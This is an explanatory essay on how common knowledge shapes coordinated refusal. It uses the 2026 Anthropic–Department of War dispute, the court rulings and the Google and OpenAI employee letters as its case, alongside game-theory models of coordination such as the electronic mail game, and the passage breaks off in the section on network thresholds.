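# Common Knowledge and Coordinated Refusal by AI Lab Employees under Government Pressure

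## What did the government demand, and who could refuse it?

Coordinated refusal happens when several people or firms decline the same demand, each partly because the others decline too. Examples include strikes and professional bans on certain kinds of work. Economists and philosophers treat it as a problem of expectations, because someone who would gladly refuse alongside others may comply if she expects to refuse alone. Her choice depends on what she believes about the others and what she thinks they believe about her. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People use public letters and pledges to try to create common knowledge.

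In February 2026, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) demanded that the AI company Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused, and the government moved to shut it out of federal work. Employees of rival companies responded with a joint public letter.

### The ultimatum

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the background, most of it undisputed. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model trained on vast amounts of text that answers questions and can carry out tasks with little supervision. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Department of Defense began using versions built for national security work. The department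 gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Throughout, Anthropic's usage policy for the department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the software itself picks a target and launches the strike. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

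In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform, and the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum that required "any lawful use" language in all the department's contracts for AI services. Such a term lets the government use a model for any purpose it considers lawful, and the supplier sets no further limits.

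Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. He argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that a promise to keep surveillance "lawful" would leave much of the danger in place, because Congress wrote the existing statutes before AI changed what a government can learn about its citizens. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

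Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. Then he set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February and listed the penalties. The department would stop doing business with Anthropic, which put the $200 million agreement at stake, and would cut the company off from business with the department's partners and other agencies. It would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a supplier's products from defence systems and from contractors' work on them. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to meet defence needs, and force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

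Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to make the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Both men allowed a phase-out of up to six months, during which the department would keep using Anthropic's technology despite the designation.

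Hegseth only threatened to use the Defense Production Act. None of the three government actions that Anthropic challenged in court (the president's order, Hegseth's order and the formal designation that followed) invoked it. Lin still found the threat revealing, because using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security days before the government declared it a hazard.

### The designation and two opposite rulings

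Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." Within two days the department's chief information officer had ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days. (Lin dates the order to 5 March; the appeals court, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), dates it to 6 March.)

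The determination rested on two statutes, and Congress assigned challenges under each to a different court. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August.

Lin's central finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. A plaintiff alleging retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not contest the second point. The evidence of motive included Hegseth's post, which attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "ideology", and a four-page memorandum in which Michael attributed the rising risk partly to the company's hostility in the press. The government then had to prove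 that it would have done the same had Anthropic stayed silent, and Lin found that it had not. The two limits had been in force for two years while the department vetted the company and praised its product, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process and misapplied the statute. Her ruling left the department free to buy its AI from whomever it likes, so even a complete victory in court would protect a company from punishment for refusing but would not save its contract.

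Four weeks later, on 25 September, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit appeals panel reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. They started from the premises that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over a current overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. The worry behind the ruling, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), was that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

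Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. The law before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law before Katsas, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the listed acts still imply bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, reports the majority's answer that to "manipulate" is merely to control skilfully and to "deny" is to decline, so the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

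Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the statute as a defence against "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She pointed out that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit that the department finds unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise faults the majority for favouring a dictionary over Congress's own account of the threats it had in mind. The objection has force because almost every software licence restricts use, and the majority's definition gives a court little basis for telling a licence from an attack.

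Both courts asked why the same officials had acted in the same week, so the statutes' wording cannot explain their split over speech. Katsas held that the department excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin held that officials punished the company for its public criticism. The difference matters to anyone planning a joint refusal, because on Lin's account the law protects the public part of a refusal, which is the part other potential refusers can see. On the majority's account, a company runs the same risk whether it declines the clause quietly or announces its reasons.

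The evidence, at least what was before Lin, is thinner than the majority's summary suggests. The best-documented refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation rested on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department before the sanctions that the company had no objection to that use. Anthropic also cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department has deployed it. The government has a better argument about the next model, which Anthropic could alter before delivery.

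Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also argues that he skipped the advance notice Congress required and justified this with one conclusory sentence about urgency, that an American company got less process than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do, and that the majority overlooked the department's own statements about its motive. As of 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected that it would, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the exclusion under the 2018 Act stands,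 while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors.

Refusing alone cost Anthropic less than Hegseth's post implied, but still a great deal. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that government lawyers conceded during the San Francisco case that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would remove 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue and cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it. The appeals court, however, described the harm as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one private company when it declined to suspend the designation in April, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic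 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Who can refuse what

A company can decline a contract, or sign one but refuse a particular clause. It can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which builds the refusal into the product. A clause in a usage policy is weaker. Anthropic could not technically enforce its two limits on the department or directly see what the department did with Claude, so the limits held only as far as the department honoured them. No company can stop the government from buying elsewhere.

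Employees have no contract with the government, so they can only withhold labour from their employer. An engineer can turn down a task, join a strike or resign, and legal protection varies greatly among the three. Any of these affects the government only if the employer then finds the work too hard to staff or not worth insisting on. A deployed Claude model keeps running without Anthropic's help, so a walkout by the company's engineers could affect the department's next model but not its current one.

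Signing a letter tells others what the signer thinks, and perhaps what she would do, but it withholds nothing. The OpenAI and Google employees who filed a brief for Anthropic in the Washington case, in their personal capacities, did something similar. Executives still controlled their companies' contracts.

### A game with two labs

Suppose two AI labs receive the same demand, and each must refuse or comply without knowing what the other will do. A lab that complies gets 0, which represents doing business on the government's terms. If both refuse, the government backs down because it has no other supplier of similar quality, and each lab gets 3. A lab that refuses alone loses the contract, is punished and gets −4. The numbers are invented, but the −4 represents an outcome like Anthropic's position in March 2026.

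| One lab's payoff | The other lab refuses | The other lab complies |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses | 3 | −4 |
| It complies | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability, in one lab's judgement, that the other will refuse. Refusing then earns on average

3*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 4,

and complying earns 0 for certain. Refusing is at least as good when 7*p* − 4 ≥ 0, that is, when *p* ≥ 4/7, or about 57 percent. This 4/7 is the lab's threshold probability. A lab that gives its rival even odds of refusing expects −0.5 from refusing and complies, although both labs would prefer the outcome in which both refuse.

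The game has two stable outcomes, one where both labs refuse and one where both comply. A lab that switched alone would get 0 instead of 3 in the first case and −4 instead of 0 in the second. Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium, and they call a game like this, in which the best choice depends on matching what enough others do, a coordination game. Expectations on either side of 4/7 tend to confirm themselves. Two labs that each put the other's chance of refusing at 90 percent will both refuse, and two that put it at 10 percent will both comply, even if their views of the demand itself are identical.

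More generally, if refusing together gains *G* and refusing alone loses *L*, the threshold probability is *L*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is 3, tripling the penalty for refusing alone from 4 to 12 raises the threshold from 57 to 80 percent. The government can raise the threshold this way without punishing people who refuse together or changing anyone's mind about autonomous weapons.

This result depends heavily on the table's assumption that a lab gets 0 if it complies while its rival refuses. In practice, the complying lab may pick up the rival's business. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal on the same day the government broke with Anthropic. If this gain is *g*, the threshold probability becomes 4/(7 − *g*), which is two-thirds when *g* is 1 and complete certainty when *g* is 3. Above 3, complying is better for each lab whatever the other does, so the coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.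 Both labs would still do better if both refused, but even certainty that its rival will refuse no longer gives a lab enough reason to do the same. Which game the labs faced in 2026 depends largely on how much a rival stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

Employees face the same problem as the two labs. Suppose an employer asks two engineers to adapt a model for surveillance. If both refuse, the employer drops the project. If only one refuses, the other does the work and the one who refused loses her job. With the same payoffs as the labs, each engineer should refuse only if she thinks there is at least a 4/7 chance that the other will too.

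In a larger group, each person's decision also depends on how many others refuse. Suppose twenty engineers could do the work and the project needs eight of them. Refusal succeeds only if at least thirteen decline, so each refuser needs at least twelve others to join her. With the same payoffs, she should decline only if she thinks the chance of reaching that threshold number is at least 4/7. A lab that sees its rival's engineers declining the work has reason to think the rival is more likely to refuse, and so to refuse itself.

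## What did employees' letters achieve at Google and OpenAI in 2026?

A lab can judge whether its rival will refuse partly from what the rival's staff will tolerate. In the last days before Anthropic's deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI tried to make this visible. By Thursday 26 February they were signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the signers argued the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies and hoping that each would yield because it expected the other to. They wrote that the tactic could succeed only "if none of us know where the others stand". Reece (2026) reproduces a passage that gives the letter's purpose as "to create shared understanding and solidarity". In the two-lab game, the signers were trying to raise each lab's estimate of the probability that the other would refuse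 above the threshold.

The signers asked the leaders of both companies to "stand together to continue to refuse" the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* gives the full request. The word "continue" was shrewd because it treated refusal as the position both companies already held. The signers did not say what they would do if their leaders gave in, and nobody promised to strike, resign or turn down work.

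Only current employees of the two companies could sign, and the organisers checked each signer's employment. The organisers worked at neither company and described themselves as unaffiliated with any AI company, party or advocacy group. Signers could withhold their names from the public, and Engadget found that about half did. Anonymity probably brought in people with more to lose, but it also made the letter less useful to an engineer deciding whether to turn down a task. She could see how many people had signed but not whether the anonymous signers included anyone on her own team, and she had to trust the organisers that those signers existed.

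The open letter had just over 200 signatures at 5:30 p.m. Pacific time on 26 February, more than 160 from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. Engadget counted over 450 the next day. By 28 February, 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees had signed, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, put the total at nearly 900 on 10 March. The 28 February signatories were about 0.3 percent of the workforce at Google's parent company and roughly 1 percent of OpenAI's, based on Axios's figures of nearly 200,000 and fewer than 10,000 employees. The Google percentage somewhat understates the letter's support, because many of the company's employees have nothing to do with its Gemini models.

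### OpenAI signs first

For a few hours, the signers seemed to be getting what they wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) made the memo public on 27 February. Altman also told CNBC that day that he did not think the Pentagon should be threatening companies with the Defense Production Act.

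That Friday afternoon, Sam Altman told an all-hands meeting that an agreement with the Department of War was taking shape (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). He said the government was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract (Fortune, 2026). He announced the deal in a post that night, hours after President Trump's order against Anthropic, and asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms.

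OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The company argued that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its "safety stack" (the filters and checks around a model), and involve its own security-cleared staff. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply chain risk.

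The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than the list. It lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". It says the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so where none of these requires human control, the clause does not either. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stand today, and that later changes would not loosen it. But in the published passage, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a date that would clearly fix which version applies. OpenAI also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, which a cloud-only deployment rules out. That argument covers a drone that carries its own model, but it does not obviously cover software in a data centre that picks targets and passes them on.

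Altman defended the deal over the weekend in a question session on X, and conceded that the "optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Some employees dissented openly and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. On Monday 2 March, Altman admitted that rushing the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’*) and announced additions to the agreement.

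The new wording provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons" and explicitly forbids the purchase of commercial personal data for this purpose. This is a real change, because legal experts say that agencies may lawfully buy such data from brokers and analyse it with AI, so a contract requiring only lawful use would have let them do so with OpenAI's models. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Still, "intentionally" leaves room to argue that surveillance as a by-product is allowed, and the additions did not change the weapons clause. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the revision on 3 March, the two sides had agreed the language but not formally signed it. Altman told staff around the same time that OpenAI does not "get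 to make operational decisions" about how the military uses its tools (The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn't 'get to make operational decisions'*).

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in early March. She accepted that AI has a role in national security. She objected that the company had rushed the announcement before defining the guardrails, Landymore reports in *Open Season*.

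### The campaign inside Google

Most of what the public knows about the argument inside Google comes from Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, who was on the losing side. He published a long essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), in July. He mostly left out private conversations and told readers to discount the parts they cannot check. His dates, and the documents and press reports he quotes, deserve more trust than his interpretations of other people's motives.

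Turner's theory of leverage differed from the open letter's. He thought Google would tolerate losing a hundred research engineers, because AI work depends on a few people who are hard to replace. He believed he needed perhaps ten of those people, or just one: Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

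On 26 February Turner posted in DeepMind's internal discussion channel, urging the industry to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He writes that one aim was to create common knowledge among employees that they were not alone in their discomfort. He also noted who had left a heart and wrote to them privately about a petition, which asked Dean to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed the two red lines. Within a day or two about 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division had signed it. The petition was meant to stay internal, but the New York Times soon reported it. The Decoder's summary of that report put the number of signers at more than 100 at that point.

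The petitioners narrowed their request before any bargaining began. They explained in a footnote that many signers opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but that they had asked only about Americans to improve their chances, a choice Turner now regrets.

Turner also sought outside help. On 25 February he was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, chairs its steering committee. By Turner's account, Russell agreed to seek a statement supporting Anthropic's right to refuse, and a show of hands in the hall was nearly unanimous in favour. The vote let people in the hall see that others agreed, but nobody at Google or in the Pentagon saw it. The association promised a poll of members, then dropped it. Its interim director gave Turner several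 reasons, including that it needed more time and was unsure which principle to cite.

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a court brief supporting it. They warned that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. Dean also signed, making him the only Google executive to break publicly with the company's silence. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, organised the brief, and Turner says he recruited eight of the eighteen signers from DeepMind and approached Dean himself. He also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief for the company, but Google did not file one, although Microsoft did.

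The brief seems to have made some Pentagon officials more wary of Google. On 18 March the New York Times, in a passage that Turner reproduces, reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on the company. They remembered that it had dropped Project Maven, a drone-footage contract, after employees protested in 2018. According to one former official, the Google signatures on the brief had added to the worry that the company might agree now and withdraw again later.

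Turner spent his vacation days on a 25-page counter-proposal. It allowed missile defence, logistics and most intelligence analysis, but ruled out systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, and the use of bulk data to profile people who are not already under investigation. A seven-member review body under the chief scientist would advise on contracts. Management could overrule it, but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to the AI staff. Turner took the proposal to lunch with Dean on 17 March. Dean did not take up the idea of heading the review body, and Turner discloses nothing else about the conversation. On 1 April he messaged Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, directly. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received an evaluation.

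Throughout March, senior managers told him that leadership shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He thought they were wrong and wrote a memo explaining why. Even if these assurances were sincere, they harmed the campaign, because an employee who believed them had little reason to sign anything or threaten to leave.

### Google's deal

In late April, as word of an imminent deal leaked, employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported more than 560 signers, over 20 of them directors, vice presidents and senior researchers, and the total soon passed 600. They went further than the February signers by asking Google to "reject any classified workloads". They argued that on a classified network nobody at the company could see whether the military was using Gemini for surveillance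 or killing (IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*). Turner thought this was the wrong place to draw the line, but signed because he thought it was better than having no line.

Reports came out on 27 April that Google had signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement records the parties' view that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. This wording creates no obligation, and under another term Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

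Lawyers and researchers who compared the two deals thought Google's was weaker. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who found that OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance and Google's gave none. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence called Google's "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that the rest might undercut the guarantee.

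Google defended itself briefly. In an internal memo, it told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military, but did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement. Management said that providing access to its commercial models through an API (a channel through which other software sends requests to a model), on "industry-standard" terms, was a responsible way to support national security. Turner objects that people hear "API access" and picture Google screening the requests, whereas he guesses that Google sees nothing on a sealed military network. Google has not explained how it could monitor such use, and even if it did monitor it, the contract would give it no veto.

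In an interview, Hassabis argued more broadly that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with governments. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles" and that they had always required benefits to outweigh harms substantially. But Google's 2018 principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and certain surveillance, and the company removed those prohibitions in February 2025 in an update that Hassabis co-wrote. He can fairly defend that change, but it contradicts his claim that the principles are the same.

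Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, then presented the department's new agreements with Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and four other companies as a "counterstatement" to the dispute, and spoke of the biggest technology companies backing "all lawful use cases". The February letter had tried to show each company that others would refuse, but Michael could now point to eight that had accepted.

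### The resignations

Turner left after the signing with no job to go to, having turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. In June René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of the Android platform, resigned over the same contract, writing to colleagues that Google's management had "lost its moral compass" (TechRadar). By then, workers at DeepMind's London office had voted to unionise (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

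Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, stopped work the day after the April deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel as well as the Pentagon contract, and that she no longer believed the technology would do society more good than harm.

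Dean left in August to found a startup with three other senior AI researchers, saying the team wanted the fun and freedom of doing so. Turner credits him with honouring his 2018 pledge, but grants that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon. Dean also said Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep the group. That supports Turner's premise, since Google evidently did not think Dean would be easy to replace.

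It does not support his further claim that Dean could have stopped the deal. Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because a threat would have won at least some binding terms. But the outcome would be the same if Dean had threatened to leave and Pichai had decided that a fight with the administration was worse than losing him, or if the Pentagon had refused to accept binding limits from anyone after Anthropic. In a shorter version of the essay, for Transformer, Turner considers that Dean and Hassabis may have done everything they could and failed.

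### Which effects can be shown

| What employees did | Number | What they asked for | Penalty they threatened | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided", from 26 February | Nearly 900 by 10 March | Both companies refuse surveillance of Americans and autonomous killing | None | OpenAI signed on 27 February and added surveillance terms in March |
| Petition to Jeff Dean, late February | About 250 | Dean tries to stop a deal that crosses those lines | None reported | Dean backed Anthropic in court |
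| Court brief, 9 March | More than 30 | The court sides with Anthropic | None | Some Pentagon officials grew warier of Google |
| Letter to Sundar Pichai, late April | About 600 | Google refuses all classified work | None reported | Google signed |

Neither company refused, so the letters failed on their main request. The case for a smaller success is stronger at OpenAI, which signed on a Friday and by Monday was announcing new limits on surveillance. Axios reported that the revision followed widespread backlash, but the backlash also came from customers and commentators, and Altman was answering all of them at once. OpenAI would probably have changed the wording without the letter, because the boycott did not depend on it and Anthropic had already made surveillance the centre of the argument. Employees' anger contributed something, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that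 was due to the letter rather than to what staff told their managers directly.

The effect at Google is harder to judge. The Times report is decent evidence that the court brief, together with the memory of Maven, made some officials doubt the company, though the link to the brief rests on a single former official. Turner thinks this made the Pentagon hesitate, and Google did sign two months after OpenAI. But the delay has other possible causes, since the Pentagon already had OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI and was in less of a hurry. The doubt may even have worked against the signers. If officials feared that Google would back out, they had a reason to insist on terms that gave it no veto. The Pentagon got such terms, though no evidence shows that this is why.

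The employees' letters did not cause Google to withdraw from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Google notified the government on 11 February, two weeks before the first letter. It withdrew after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of "resourcing".

Comparing the companies suggests that public scrutiny mattered more than the number of signatures. Google had about six times as many signers as OpenAI on 28 February but ended up with the looser contract. OpenAI announced its deal on a day when the whole industry was watching and could compare it with its rival's refusal. Google never announced its contract to its own staff, and a DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues did not know the April letter existed. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, said that the company had since shut down many of the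 internal mailing lists and the social network that staff once used to organise, and that layoffs had weakened their position. Two companies are a small sample, but both histories fit the idea that management gave ground when outsiders could see what it had signed.

Events also tested the signers' theory that the Pentagon's strategy worked only while nobody knew where the others stood. By the end of February, hundreds of employees at both companies had made their position known, and Altman had told his staff, in a memo the press then published, that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon within a day of that memo. It maintains that it kept to the red lines and so never broke ranks, a claim made possible by the contract's vague terms. Google's leaders learned that neither a rival's declared red lines nor the views of its staff, who had not said they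 would stop working, predicted what the rival would sign.

Some senior employees at Google were apparently prepared to go further. Turner writes that several had told him they would put their foot down with Pichai if Dean did so first. Turner had built the plan around Dean alone because he thought Google could break up a larger group by offering a few members retention bonuses, after which the rest, unsure of one another, would stay. Dean took no public stand, so the others never had to act. Nothing in Turner's essay suggests that Pichai or the Pentagon knew about the employees' promise, and it could not have affected their decisions if they didn't.

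## Why is it not enough that each worker privately agrees?

When workers each make a promise to one organiser, as some did to Turner at Google, they still don't know what their colleagues will do. A whole team can object to a project and keep working on it, because someone who will refuse only if others do needs to know that they will.

### From private opinion to common knowledge

In the earlier example of twenty engineers, the project stops only if at least thirteen decline the work. Suppose fifteen would decline if they expected enough others to do the same, but they have never discussed it, so nobody knows there are fifteen. An organiser asks each engineer in confidence and adds up the answers, which gives her private knowledge of the total. If she emails the total to each engineer separately, it becomes mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it. But no engineer can tell whether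 anyone else got the email, so each may still fear declining alone. If the organiser instead reads the total aloud with all twenty in the room, it becomes common knowledge, because everyone hears it and sees the others hearing it.

At depth one of mutual knowledge, everyone knows a fact. At depth two, everyone also knows that everyone knows it. Common knowledge includes every depth. *Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks* (Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues, 2018) credits the philosopher David Lewis with first making the idea explicit and the game theorist Robert Aumann with formalizing it mathematically. In his 1969 book on convention, Lewis wanted to explain how people keep to customs they never formally agreed on. A driver who keeps to the right relies on other drivers knowing the custom and expecting her to know it too.

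In Aumann's 1976 definition, two situations are linked if at least one person could not tell them apart. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation that can be reached from the actual one by following these links. The emailed total fails this test after two links. An engineer cannot rule out that her neighbour's email did not arrive, and a neighbour without an email could not rule out that only two people are willing.

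### Messages that may not arrive

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that people may not be able to fix this by confirming that they got the message, however many confirmations arrive. The argument is easiest to follow with the payoffs of the two-lab game, in which each lab gets 3 if both refuse, a lab that refuses alone gets −4, and a lab that complies gets 0.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a government contract contains a dangerous clause, and only Lab A sees the contract. If the clause is there, the payoffs are the same as above. If it is not, refusing is pointless, and a lab that refuses loses 4 whatever the other does. When Lab A finds the clause, its computer automatically sends Lab B a message. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a one in ten chance of being lost.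 Each lab can see how many messages its own computer has sent and received.

1. If Lab A finds no clause, it complies.
2. Suppose Lab B has received nothing. Either there is no clause (probability 0.5), or there is one and the first message went astray (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The first explanation is ten times as likely, and if it is true, A is complying. So B complies.
3. Suppose Lab A has found the clause and sent its message, but has received no confirmation. Either its message went astray (0.1), or the message arrived and B's reply went astray (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The first explanation has a probability of 0.1/0.19, about 53 percent, and in that case B has received nothing and complies. The chance that B refuses is therefore at most 47 percent. A's threshold probability is 4/7, or 57 percent, so A complies.
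4. Suppose Lab B has received A's message and replied, but has heard nothing more. The same arithmetic gives a 53 percent chance that its reply never arrived, in which case A is complying by step 3. So B complies too.

The same reasoning applies to every further message. Even after fifty deliveries, when both labs know about the clause, know that the other knows, and so on through many levels, both comply. A more reliable network would not change this. If only one message in a thousand were lost, the 47 percent would rise to just under 50, because a lab waiting for a reply would still think it almost equally likely that its own message or the reply had been lost.

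If workers gained 5 instead of 3 by refusing together, the threshold probability would be 4/9, or 44 percent, and the argument would break down at step 3. Lowering the penalty for refusing alone or raising the value of success therefore makes a refusal less dependent on perfect information.

### How much belief is enough

Hardly anyone has common knowledge in the strict sense, since any listener might have been daydreaming. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced certainty with probability. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* lists this among the more plausible accounts of what people know when strict common knowledge seems impossible.

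In the two-lab game, *p* has to be at least 4/7. Suppose that, instead of exchanging messages, the labs rely on a single newspaper report about the clause, which each has a 90 percent chance of seeing, independently of the other. A lab that has seen the report thinks it 90 percent likely that the other has too, and knows that if the other has seen it, it is reasoning in the same way. If both labs follow the rule "refuse if you have seen the report", refusing earns 7 × 0.9 − 4 = 2.3 on average, against 0 for complying, so neither lab gains by abandoning the rule. Even a 60 percent chance of seeing the report would be enough, with an average gain of 0.2.

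The newspaper works where fifty confirmations failed, even though it is as unreliable as the messages were. The lab that sent the last message is always less than 4/7 sure that it arrived, and more confirmations only postpone this doubt.

Common belief at the 4/7 level makes joint refusal possible but does not guarantee it. If both labs have read the report but each still expects the other to comply, both will comply. A lab's opinion of the clause is at best evidence of what it will do, as OpenAI's deal showed.

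### Who knows whom

A workforce is more complicated than two labs, because each person talks to some colleagues and not others. The game theorist Michael Chwe studied how much the pattern of contacts matters. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of participants, including herself, that she needs before she will act. Friends tell each other their thresholds, and nobody acts unless she is certain that enough others will.

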